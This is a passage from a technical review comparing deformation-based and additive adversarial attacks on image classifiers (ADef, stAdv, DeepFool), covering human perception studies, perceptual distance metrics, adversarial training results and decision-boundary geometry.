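DeepFool minimises Σ r(p)². To first order, then, an unsmoothed ADef step is a DeepFool step in which changes get less weight where the image is steep. In the two-pixel example used to derive ADef, the classifier's gradient was 6 at one pixel and −8 at the other, and the image had a slope of 0.5 at both. ADef's arrows raise the first pixel by 0.3 and lower the second by 0.4, which is the same as DeepFool's step. If the slope at the second pixel is 0.25 instead, DeepFool's step stays the same, but ADef raises the first pixel by 0.58 and lowers the second by 0.19, because an arrow of a given length now closes more of the gap at the first pixel than at the second.

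### Colour restricts the possible changes

In a colour image, a deformation changes all three channels at a pixel through a single displacement vector with two coordinates. Suppose a brown dog with red, green and blue values of (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) stands in front of a grey wall at (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). From the dog to the wall, the channels rise by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so any displacement at the edge changes them in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 and cannot brighten the red alone. Where the channels have gradients in different directions, more changes are possible, but they still form only a plane in the three-dimensional space of colour changes.

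Ruoss and colleagues checked how well their pixel ranges describe deformed colour images by sampling 10,000 fields with arrows of up to one pixel. The sampled values covered 98.8% of the computed ranges on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, close to the 99.1% on greyscale MNIST. But this check can't reveal the missing colour combinations, because it compares the ranges one value at a time, and a suitable arrow can take any single channel to the end of its range.

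ADef's formula is nearly the same as DeepFool's, and without smoothing it permits nearly the same small changes to a greyscale image. The larger differences between deformations and additive perturbations come from the smoothing, which rules out most patterns of pixel change, and from the size measure, which counts a large change at an edge as a small movement. This is an inference from the first-order formulas that neither Alaifari and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues report, and it is weaker for colour images.

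How much the smoothing rules out depends on the width of the filter. Suppose the arrows of a deformation field point left and right in alternate rows. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the width used for ImageNet, shrinks these arrows to 1.4% of their length in one pass, and to about 0.02% in the two passes ADef applies. At the width used for MNIST, 0.5 pixels, two passes leave a third of the length. ADef could therefore still move neighbouring pixels in different directions on MNIST, while on ImageNet it has to move small groups of pixels together. Even a smooth field can produce pixel changes that alternate from one pixel to the next, because it shifts any fine texture in the photograph.

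### Whether the attacks move shapes or rearrange pixels

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, argue that attacks with free displacement fields, which they call flow-based attacks, don't change shapes. In attacked images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the photograph collection Caltech-256, they saw pixels that had changed places or blurred together within small regions, whatever the weight on stAdv's smoothness penalty. One reason they give is that networks are already sensitive to small rearrangements where colours change abruptly, so the search can succeed without larger changes. The other is that the objective doesn't describe a change of shape, whereas a rotation attack has an equation for one.

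Whether a deformation is geometric depends on whether neighbouring pixels move together, not on how far they move. ADef's movements on ImageNet are so small that they blend adjacent pixels without visibly moving any part of an object. For example, if the arrow at a pixel points 0.6 pixels to the right, the pixel's new value is 40% its own and 60% its right-hand neighbour's. But sliding an entire photograph by 0.6 pixels would blend adjacent pixels in the same way, and a slide is clearly geometric.

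The filter-width tests are more informative. A 1-pixel filter hardly lowered ADef's success rate, so the attack doesn't need to move each pixel separately. An 8-pixel filter lowered it from about 99% to 68%, so local movement fools Inception-v3 more easily than broad movement, which fits Sun and colleagues' account. Still, broad, smooth deformations of at most 3 pixels fooled the network on most of the photographs.

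An object's appearance in a picture depends on its lighting and material, which determine how bright each point is, and on its geometry, which determines where each point appears. Xiao and colleagues argue that earlier attacks changed only the brightness of points and that stAdv changes their positions. The digits stAdv produces look smoothly bent and rarely show noise, and handwriting varies in similar ways. Alaifari and colleagues also note that deformations include many natural transformations, such as shifts.

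Xiao and colleagues also ran a test that bears on the dispute, although they meant it to evaluate a defence. They replaced each pixel of an attacked image with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it, which should cancel fine noise but leave a moved edge roughly where it is. This raised accuracy to around 70% on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, and they cite about 80% for Carlini–Wagner. On stAdv's CIFAR-10 images, accuracy reached only 45% and 50% on the two networks, so stAdv's changes probably contain more than pixel-level noise. The evidence is not strong, because they don't report the networks' accuracy on blurred originals, and on one MNIST network the averaging restored accuracy to 80% even against stAdv.

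Sun and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not measure whether outlines had moved. In their robustness tests, they replaced stAdv's smoothness penalty with a limit on the displacement vectors. Those tests therefore concern rough deformation fields, which most resemble pixel changes, and provide little evidence about smooth ones.

Image resolution explains much of the disagreement. ADef's typical displacement on MNIST is large enough to bend a stroke visibly, so it is reasonable to call the attacks geometric for digits. A displacement of 0.6 pixels can't visibly reshape anything in a 299-pixel photograph. The usual result for photographs is better described as local blending along edges, unless a wide filter forces the pixels to move together.

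### ADef, stAdv and DeepFool side by side

The sizes in this table come from different networks and are reported as different statistics, so they show what is typical for each method but can't be used to rank the methods.

| | ADef | stAdv | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity minimised | Total squared displacement at each step, before smoothing | Lead of the other labels plus weighted total variation | ℓ2 norm of each step, or another ℓp norm |
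| Solver | Repeated linearisation | L-BFGS | Repeated linearisation |
| Pixel values stay valid | Always | Always | Only with clipping or a similar correction |
| Typical size, photographs | Longest arrow 0.60 pixels (Inception-v3), 0.56 pixels (ResNet-101) | Root-mean-square arrow about 0.06 pixels (Inception-v3) | Median ℓ2 norm 0.31 (ResNet-50) |
| Typical size, MNIST | Longest arrow 1.20 pixels (MNIST-A), 1.08 pixels (MNIST-B) | Root-mean-square arrow about 1.5 pixels | 11% to 20% of the image's ℓ2 norm |

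The stAdv figures are based on the assumption that Xiao and colleagues measured displacements as fractions of the image width. They don't show that stAdv deforms photographs less than ADef does, because stAdv's root-mean-square length averages over all pixels, most of which may hardly move, while ADef's figure is the length of the longest displacement. stAdv also had to make the classifier output a label chosen in advance, while ADef could cause any wrong label.

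ADef's average ℓ∞ changes on the two ImageNet networks are about 25 times the usual limit. This is expected, because ADef measures a deformation by how far it moves pixels, not by how much it changes their values. The published figures don't show how far apart ADef and DeepFool are in ℓ2. An image's ℓ2 change is at least as large as its ℓ∞ change, so ADef's ℓ2 change must average at least 0.19, which is below DeepFool's median of 0.31. ADef changes many pixels along every edge it moves, so its average ℓ2 change is probably much larger than 0.19.

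### What people notice

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on 600 images from an ImageNet-style collection. Online workers saw an original and its deformed version side by side for 2 seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. The study collected 2,740 judgements from 93 people, at most 50 each. They chose the deformed image 47.01% of the time, with a margin of 1.96 percentage points, compared with the 50% expected if the two looked equally realistic.

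The result is slightly below 50%, so viewers did sometimes see a flaw. If they picked the original whenever they noticed something wrong and guessed otherwise, they noticed something in about 6% of trials. That is a good result for stAdv, but the question was about realism, and a viewer who sees that two photographs differ may not know which is the original.

Aydin and colleagues gave their 77 participants a harder task. With no time limit, participants compared two images, the first of which was always the original, and said whether the second was the same or slightly distorted.

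| Second image | Judged the same |
|---|---|
| The original again | 87.01% |
| Colour-only shift | 77.53% |
| stAdv | 50.51% |

Participants called stAdv's images distorted about half the time, compared with 13% for identical pairs. Many of the deformations were therefore visible to people with unlimited viewing time. This doesn't contradict the first study, since a photograph can be noticeably distorted and still look realistic. The second study is a narrower test, though. It used only ten photographs, and Aydin and colleagues made the stAdv images with their own implementation, to compare with a method they were proposing.

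In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) compared additive and spatial attacks in one study. Participants saw two images for a second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and said whether the images were the same or different. The study covered seven attacks, including ℓ2, ℓ∞ and stAdv, at three strengths each, and collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, a far lower false-alarm rate than in Aydin and colleagues' study.

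This design lets researchers compare attacks that people notice about equally often. Among the five attacks limited to one kind of change, ℓ2 attacks were the strongest for their visibility. At medium strength on a 100-label version of ImageNet, the ℓ2 attack reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 41.0%, and stAdv reduced it from 77.1% to 65.3%. On this evidence, moving pixels is not a less noticeable way to fool a classifier than changing their values. The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because Laidlaw and colleagues ran each attack on a network trained to resist that same attack, so the difference may partly reflect how well each kind of training worked.

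They also found only partial overlap between the images vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks and those vulnerable to stAdv. If the two attacks were the same search in different units, nearly the same images should be vulnerable to both. The partial overlap is consistent with the size measure and the smoothness requirement making a practical difference, although the restriction on colour changes could also contribute.

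### Distances computed by a network

Human studies take time and money. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of adversarial images made without a norm limit, puts the cost of new judgements at 293 US dollars per attack. Researchers therefore often use a computed substitute, most commonly LPIPS, which passes both images through a trained network and measures how much the network's internal activations differ. LPIPS can compare a deformed image with an additively perturbed one because it needs only the two finished images.

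In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a change. Each data point was an average for one attack at one strength, so the correlation shows that LPIPS can rank attacks by visibility, but it may be much less accurate for a single image.

Aydin and colleagues used LPIPS and a similar measure, DISTS, which also compares texture. Lower values mean a smaller visible difference.

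| Attack | CIFAR-10: LPIPS | CIFAR-10: DISTS | Photographs: LPIPS | Photographs: DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| DeepFool | 0.151 | 0.123 | – | – |

Carlini–Wagner, an additive attack, changed the images less than stAdv by both measures. DeepFool's values seem atypical, and the settings of this run are a more likely explanation than the algorithm. Its LPIPS distance was 25 times that of Carlini–Wagner and higher than the 0.118 for PGD, which doesn't minimize perturbation size. In the ImageNet comparison of minimum-norm attacks, DeepFool's perturbations were only about one and a half times as large as Carlini–Wagner's.

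A computed distance can also be attacked. Ghildyal (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used LPIPS to compare a reference image with two distorted versions, then altered the version closer to the reference until LPIPS rated the other one closer. Deformations made with stAdv could cause this reversal, and they also caused errors in other similarity measures that the attack had no access to. LPIPS is therefore least reliable on deformations designed to exploit it, and safer for checking images from attacks that didn't use it.

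### What each measure misses

The ℓ∞ norm is a poor measure of how far a deformation moves parts of an image, as an example from Alaifari and colleagues shows. Making the classifier label a 9 as a 2 took a maximum displacement of 1.39 pixels, and making it label the same 9 as a 1 took 2.53 pixels, yet the ℓ∞ norms of the changes were 0.98 and 0.96. Once a deformation has changed a pixel from black to white, a larger displacement can't increase the ℓ∞ norm.

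Maximum displacement has the opposite weakness. Ruoss and colleagues show that a one-pixel limit still allows ragged displacement fields that leave a digit obviously pixelated. Summing the squared displacements doesn't fix this, and Alfarra and colleagues point out that the sum also depends on the size of the image. Its square root is 56 pixels when a 28×28-pixel digit shifts by 2 pixels, and 448 when a 224×224-pixel photograph shifts by the same amount, although the shift is much less visible in the photograph.

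| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 or ℓ∞ change | Whether a value is new or has moved from nearby |
| Maximum displacement | Whether neighbours move together, and how much contrast they have |
| Total squared displacement | That a uniform shift is equally small in a larger image |
| Total variation | The length of a uniform shift, however far it goes |
| LPIPS or DISTS | Changes that exploit the measuring network |
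| Judgement of realism | Visible changes that leave a believable picture |
| Same-or-different judgement | Whether the difference matters to the label |

None of the three human studies asked participants what the picture showed. This omission matters more for digits than for photographs. A slight distortion is unlikely to make people mistake one photographed object for another, but a deformed digit can look realistic and have become a different digit. Xiao and colleagues' study used only photographs, so their claim that people still read the deformed digits correctly rests on the printed examples.

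An attack's visibility is also a poor predictor of how widely it works. *SCOOTER* found correlations close to zero between people's ratings of each adversarial image and the number of other networks the image fooled. The paper doesn't appear to have tested deformations, but its result is a reason to measure visibility and transfer separately.

Comparing attacks at a single size limit can also mislead. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) argues that, among additive attacks that transfer between networks, a stronger attack can look more visible than a weaker one at the same limit, yet need a smaller change to reach the same success rate. It proposes plotting success against visibility over a range of limits. The same plot would suit ADef and DeepFool, with the share of labels changed plotted against the share of people who notice a change. Both attacks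 would have to run on the same network and photographs, and the participants should also name what they see. No comparison of this kind appears to have been published.

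## Training against one kind of change and testing on the other

Adversarial training usually covers one kind of change, and a network that resists that kind may still fail on another. Resistance to pixel changes can, however, extend to very small deformations. Neighbouring pixels differ by at most 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a displacement of length L changes a pixel's value by at most L along a row or column, and by at most √2 · L diagonally. Every deformation with a maximum displacement of 0.21 pixels or less therefore stays within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, which is common for MNIST, and a network that resists every pixel change within that limit also resists these deformations.

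The guarantee covers deformations of only up to 0.02 pixels when pixel changes are limited to 8/255, a common limit for CIFAR-10. ADef's successes include deformations of up to 3 pixels, and only experiments can show whether training against pixel changes helps against deformations that large.

### ADef against trained MNIST networks

Alaifari and colleagues trained separate copies of MNIST-A and MNIST-B on ordinary digits, on digits altered by PGD and on digits deformed by ADef. They then attacked the adversarially trained copies with both methods. PGD used 40 steps of size 0.01 within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and ADef used its usual MNIST settings.

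| Network | Training | Accuracy | PGD success | ADef success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | Ordinary | 98.99% | – | 99.85% |
| MNIST-A | Against PGD | 98.36% | 5.81% | 6.67% |
| MNIST-A | Against ADef | 98.95% | 100.00% | 54.16% |
| MNIST-B | Ordinary | 98.91% | – | 99.51% |
| MNIST-B | Against PGD | 98.74% | 5.84% | 20.35% |
| MNIST-B | Against ADef | 98.79% | 100.00% | 45.07% |

Training against ADef roughly halved ADef's success rate. Training against PGD used no deformed digits, yet it cut ADef's success rate by a factor of 15 on MNIST-A and 5 on MNIST-B. PGD fooled the ADef-trained networks on every digit, so training against ADef showed no sign of helping against PGD.

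Alaifari and colleagues judge from the distribution of displacements that only the PGD-trained MNIST-A is truly robust to ADef. Some of ADef's successes on the other networks may not be real errors, because a 3-pixel deformation can turn one digit into another. They also say the result won't be conclusive without similar tests on ImageNet.

### Why stAdv succeeded more often

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on networks adversarially trained with the fast gradient sign method, with PGD, or with ensemble training, which adds adversarial examples built on other networks. The table gives stAdv's success rates.

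| Network | Fast gradient sign training | Ensemble training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 32.62% | 48.07% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, model B | 50.17% | 46.14% | 49.82% |
| MNIST, model C | 30.44% | 28.82% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 43.36% | 36.89% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 31.66% | 29.56% | 31.6% |

On the same networks, the fast gradient sign method and Carlini–Wagner succeeded on at most 9% of the digits and 23% of the CIFAR-10 images. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these defences do little against attacks that move pixels. Their attack's success rates of 28% to 50% on PGD-trained MNIST networks are also well above ADef's 7% and 20%.

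Much of that difference may come from the networks. Model C has the same layers as MNIST-B, and both had PGD training with a limit of 0.3. Their rates are fairly close, at 28.13% for stAdv on Model C and 20.35% for ADef on MNIST-B. The lowest rate, 6.67%, is for MNIST-A, which has larger filters and max-pooling, a step that keeps only the highest value in each 2-by-2 block. Pooling may make small movements matter less, but it isn't enough to protect a network by itself, because ADef fooled MNIST-A on nearly every digit when the network had no adversarial training.

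The attacks also had different constraints and goals. stAdv had no limit on displacement, which should raise its success rate, but it had to make the classifier output a label chosen in advance, which should lower it.

A bigger uncertainty is which network the stAdv examples were made to fool. Xiao and colleagues write that they tested examples "generated against model A, B, and C", which could mean either the ordinary or the adversarially trained versions. Their Carlini–Wagner results suggest the ordinary ones. If Carlini–Wagner had been run directly on the PGD-trained model C, it should have caused at least as many errors as the one-step fast gradient sign method, but it succeeded on only 0.98% of digits, compared with 2.1% for the one-step method. Carlini–Wagner perturbations only just fool the network they are made for, so they would be expected to fail on a different one.

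If the stAdv examples also came from the ordinary networks, the table measures how well examples made for one network fool another, and a new attack run directly on the tested networks would probably succeed more often. The difference was large for the 3-by-3 averaging defence, which corrected the labels of many existing stAdv examples. When Xiao and colleagues built the averaging into the network and ran stAdv again, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

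### Possible reasons for PGD's advantage on digits

Alaifari and colleagues don't explain why PGD training worked better against ADef than ADef training did. The PGD-trained network may learn to ignore intermediate greys. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) note in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that rounding every pixel to black or white is a good defence against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST. If a PGD-trained network does something similar, with a threshold of 0.5, a white pixel beside a black one keeps its effect on the scores until its arrow is more than half a pixel long.

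Such a network would resist small deformations, but it would also hide useful gradients from ADef, as in the earlier rounding example. Part of the 6.67% could therefore reflect a failed search rather than real robustness.

Tramèr and Boneh provide some evidence for this second explanation. They found that training MNIST networks against ℓ∞ attacks masks the gradients that attacks in other norms need. Even a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together seemed more robust than it was, and its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. They didn't test deformations, but ADef depends on the same pixel gradients. A gradient-free search for deformations on the PGD-trained MNIST-A would show how much of the network's robustness to deformations is real.

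The training examples could also be the cause. ADef's examples lie close to the decision boundary, whereas PGD uses its whole perturbation budget to raise the loss, so training on ADef's examples may move the boundary only a little. As the network improves, ADef also needs larger deformations, and some of the deformed digits may look like other digits while keeping their original labels. The ADef experiments don't test either effect directly.

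### Colour images

Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three datasets. For spatial training, they used one attack that combined a free displacement field with rotation, shifting, scaling and shear. The table gives accuracy averaged over several strengths of each attack.

| Dataset | Training | Under PGD | Under free fields | Under rotations, shifts and similar changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
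| MNIST | Ordinary | 29.4% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.4% | 38.2% | 12.8% |
| MNIST | Spatial | 0.2% | 27.6% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Spatial | 12.1% | 83.6% | 41.0% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 4.7% | 34.6% | 49.7% |
| Caltech-256 | PGD | 82.4% | 88.0% | 21.7% |
| Caltech-256 | Spatial | 6.9% | 88.8% | 65.0% |

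The MNIST rows agree with the ADef result, although the attack and the training were different. PGD training again protected digits from free fields better than training on deformations did. On CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, training on deformations worked better, as one would normally expect, but PGD training still gave most of the benefit.

*Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) gives a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10, because one of its networks was trained on free fields alone. The deformation attack allows arrows of up to 0.3 pixels, or 1% of the image width. Each step changes all the arrows by the same length, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, as in the lowest-maximum step derived earlier for ADef. A joint attack deforms the image and then adds a perturbation of up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy under 20-step attacks for networks trained with multi-step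 attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Free fields | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Free fields | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |

Each kind of training helped against the other attack. Pixel training gave about 64% as much protection against free fields as free-field training did, and free-field training gave about 42% as much protection against PGD as pixel training did. Here, unlike on MNIST, training on deformations was the best defence against them.

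The benefit varies by dataset. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, Zhang and Wang found that PGD training raised accuracy under free fields from 7.3% to 76.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, accuracy reached only 24.6% with PGD training.

Sun and colleagues suggest that PGD training and free-field training each help against the other's attack because both make the network rely on outlines. They computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the correct label's score, averaging the gradients over 100 noisy copies of each image. On Caltech-256, the PGD-trained network responded mainly to a few pixels along object outlines. The network trained on free fields also responded to outlines, though with more noise, while rotation training spread the response over more of the image. These patterns fit the results but don't prove that relying on outlines causes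 the robustness.

### The conflict with rotations and shifts

Sun and colleagues found that PGD training made all three of their networks worse at handling rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 57.3% to 18.9%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simple statistical model.

In the model, an image has a label y of +1 or −1 and d + 1 pixel values. One value, x₀, is a strong clue, with mean y and standard deviation 1/α for some constant α. The other d values are weak clues, with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d.

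If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η is 0.02. The sign of x₀ gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The sign of the sum of the weak clues does equally well, because the sum has a mean of 200 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 100.

An ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 2η, here 0.04, can shift every weak clue and change the sum's mean from +200 to −200. A classifier that uses the sum is then right only 2.3% of the time, while one that uses x₀ is still right 97.3% of the time because 0.04 is small compared with x₀'s mean of 1.

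A spatial attack has the opposite effect. Shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis can move x₀ to any of 49 positions. A classifier that reads only the usual position of x₀ then gets a weak clue instead, and the attacker can almost always choose a shift that gives that clue the wrong sign. The classifier that sums the weak clues remains accurate because rearranging them hardly affects their sum.

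Tramèr and Boneh show that no cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. If the spatial attack can move x₀ to N positions, the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

where the last term shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √N. As N grows, the bound approaches the 50% error rate of a classifier that gives every image the same label.

The theorem is about rotations and shifts. A shift is a displacement field whose arrows are all equal, so the same bound applies to free fields with arrows long enough to include those shifts. A shift of 3 pixels along each axis needs arrows of 4.2 pixels. Arrows of 0.3 pixels can only blend a pixel's value with those of its neighbours. This may be why pixel training helped against the small fields of Zhang and Wang but made rotations and shifts more harmful elsewhere. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their model is much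 simpler than real images, so the theorem doesn't prove that every image classifier faces the same conflict.

They also consider an attacker who combines the two kinds of change, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. For a linear classifier, combining two ℓp attacks does no more harm than the better of the two alone, because the harm from each is proportional to its budget. Combining ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts can be stronger than either, because half the spatial budget can do much more than half the harm. In the example, the lowest of 49 weak clues is on average about 2.2 standard deviations below their mean, and the lowest of 24 is still about 1.9 below. The attacker can therefore give up half the positions, lose little of the spatial attack's effect, and use the rest of the budget for pixel changes.

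### Training on both

The simplest way to train against several attacks is to run all of them on every training image. Tramèr and Boneh compare an "avg" strategy, which trains on all the resulting examples, with a "max" strategy, which trains only on the one with the highest loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained against several kinds of change usually had error 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each one alone. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting the attacks from different points, so the true error of some of their ℓp-trained networks may be higher than reported.

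Zhang and Wang instead train on images that contain both changes at once. Each step of their attack updates the displacement field, runs the network again on the deformed image, and then updates the additive perturbation. In the multi-step table above, accuracy under the joint attack was 29.6% with this training, compared with 11.6% and 13.4% with single-attack training. Joint training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 76.4% and protected less against free fields than training on free fields alone.

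Their main results look much better. With only one attack step per training image, the joint network reached 92.1% accuracy on unaltered images, 64.0% under PGD, 68.0% under free fields and 53.1% under the joint attack. Updating both changes from a single gradient computation, without the second run of the network, lowered accuracy under PGD to 32.6%.

These figures may overstate robustness. When Zhang and Wang increased PGD from 20 steps to 100, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%, so the shorter attack had missed many errors. Their most accurate network under PGD had trained with a pixel limit of only 2/255, yet it kept 67.5% accuracy under the 100-step attack at 8/255. That is surprisingly high and could be due to gradient masking. PGD examples made on a second network trained the same way were less effective than a direct attack, leaving accuracy at 82.4%, which is some evidence that the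 network's gradients are useful to the attack. A gradient-free attack would be a better check.

A fixed mixture of attacks can also let one of them dominate. Sun and colleagues found that the "max" strategy became almost the same as PGD training when PGD was strong, because PGD nearly always produced the highest loss. Their alternative, Pareto adversarial training, adjusts the weights of four losses during training, one for unaltered images and one for each of the three attacks. It keeps the weighted losses close to each other, subject to a setting r that determines how much the three attacks count in total.

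With strong PGD examples on CIFAR-10, switching from equal weights to adjusted weights with r = 3.7 raised accuracy on unaltered images from 56.4% to 79.7% and robustness to rotations and shifts from 51.4% to 67.6%. However, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 58.7% under PGD and from 82.5% to 77.6% under free fields, so adjusting the weights improved the balance but did not remove the trade-off.

### Training on ManiFool's transformations

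Kanbak and colleagues report that fine-tuning a network on the small transformations ManiFool finds makes it more invariant to them. Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019) tried a similar idea on medical images in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*. They ran ManiFool on each image until the predicted label changed, then moved the image back to just before the decision boundary. They then trained new networks on equal numbers of transformed and original images.

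They used 1,300 photographs of skin lesions and 11,617 regions from mammograms, and trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 on each collection. Compared with networks trained on random rotations and flips, the ManiFool networks were up to 2.7 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images, though Inception-v3 gained nothing on mammograms. The gains were larger on images altered by random affine transformations, which can shift, rotate, stretch or shear an image. For example, ResNet-18's accuracy on these images rose from 69.6% to 79.0% for skin lesions and from 68.5% to 79.7% for mammograms.

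Some of that gain may come simply from training on affine transformations, since the comparison networks had seen only rotations and flips. Networks trained on random affine transformations would have been a fairer baseline. The tests also used random transformations, so they don't show how well the networks would resist an attack. Paschali and colleagues also didn't test whether the training helped against pixel changes.

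### Deformation training for Segment Anything

More recent work uses deformations to prepare a model for unfamiliar images. In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) trained parts of SAM2, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever object a user clicks on. They trained a second network to produce a displacement field for each image in one pass, because solving for each field, as ADef does, would slow training down. They rewarded this network for fields that made SAM2 do badly. Another network altered colours and contrast.

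Deforming an image in this task changes the correct answer, because the object's outline moves with its pixels. Zhou and colleagues therefore apply the same deformation field to the correct outline. This avoids a problem with training on deformed digits, which can leave labels that no longer match the images.

They trained on one collection of video frames and tested on 23 other datasets. The table gives the average segmentation score out of 100. All versions after the first two also estimate how uncertain the model is about each pixel.

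| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| SAM2 without further training | 67.7 |
| SAM2 with ordinary further training | 79.7 |
| With uncertainty estimates | 79.9 |
| With PGD examples | 79.9 |
| With deformations | 80.4 |
| With colour and contrast changes | 80.7 |
| With random noise | 80.8 |
| With deformations and colour and contrast changes | 81.6 |

Deformations alone added half a point, slightly less than random noise did. The combination did better than either part alone, and it also improved a measure of how well the model's uncertainty matched its errors, from 55.4 to 63.7. Random noise and PGD examples both lowered that measure.

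These tests measure performance on new kinds of images. Zhou and colleagues used their deformation network only during training, so the scores can't show whether a new attack that searches for deformations would still make the trained SAM2 fail.

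## What the results show about decision boundaries

A successful minimum-norm attack stops at or just past a decision boundary, so its results also measure how far the boundary is from the input and, less directly, what shape the boundary has.

### How close the boundary is

On ImageNet photographs, SuperDeepFool reached the boundary of an ordinary ResNet-50 at a median ℓ2 distance of 0.09. ADef reached the boundary of Inception-v3 with an average maximum displacement of 0.6 pixels. A better search can only lower these figures, so it is much safer to claim that boundaries are close than to claim that a defence has moved them away.

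Ordinary training brings the decision boundary closer to the images. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, ran DeepFool after each pass through the training data, on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The average distance to the boundary rose sharply after the first pass and then fell, even late in training, when the networks already made few errors. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary, and misclassified images were closer to it than correctly classified ones.

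Mickisch and colleagues found evidence against two explanations for the shrinking distances, overfitting and a lack of capacity. The test error was still falling while the distances shrank, whereas overfitting should raise it. A lack of capacity should affect the same network however it is trained, but adversarial training kept the distances fairly large. DeepFool overestimates distances by different amounts on different networks, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But DeepFool could produce a false decline only if it became more accurate as training went on.

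A boundary could also be close to an image in just one direction, like a spike pointing at it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the smallest one perpendicular to all those already found, until they had 50. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks under perturbations of several ℓ2 sizes along the first and tenth of these directions.

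| ℓ2 size | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

On the ordinary network, every image had at least ten perpendicular directions that changed its label within a distance of 0.5. The boundary was also fairly close along random mixtures of the 50 directions. This second result is weaker because Paiton and colleagues left out mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range, and these made up as much as 60% of the mixtures on the ordinary network. On MNIST, where most pixels are already at 0 or 1, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over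 95% of the images.

These results count against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie at the tips of sharp spikes, as does an earlier experiment by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017). In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, they took pairs of images that the network CaffeNet labelled the same and looked for a path between them along which the label never changed. If the straight line failed, they moved its midpoint back into the region for that label and tried again on each half. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and for all 1,000 pairs in which one image was an adversarial example, so these adversarial examples were connected to the region of ordinary images with the same predicted label.

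However, connectedness is a weak property in a space with so many dimensions. The method also succeeded when one of the two images was random noise that an attack had pushed into the label's region.

### Why few steps don't prove that a boundary is flat

DeepFool usually needs fewer than four steps and ADef about four on a photograph. The number of steps depends on how evenly the score gap closes along the path, not on how the boundary curves to either side of it, so these low counts don't show that the boundary is nearly flat.

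Two examples with two pixels (u, v) show the difference. If the gap is u² + v² − 1, the boundary is a circle of radius 1, and DeepFool crosses it from (0.9, 0) in a single step of 0.19/1.8 ≈ 0.106. If the gap is 1 − e^(5(1−u)), the boundary is the straight line u = 1. Starting from u = 0, DeepFool takes steps no longer than 0.2 and needs seven of them to come within about 0.001 of the line.

ADef's step count is even harder to interpret because it also depends on how evenly the brightness changes along each arrow.

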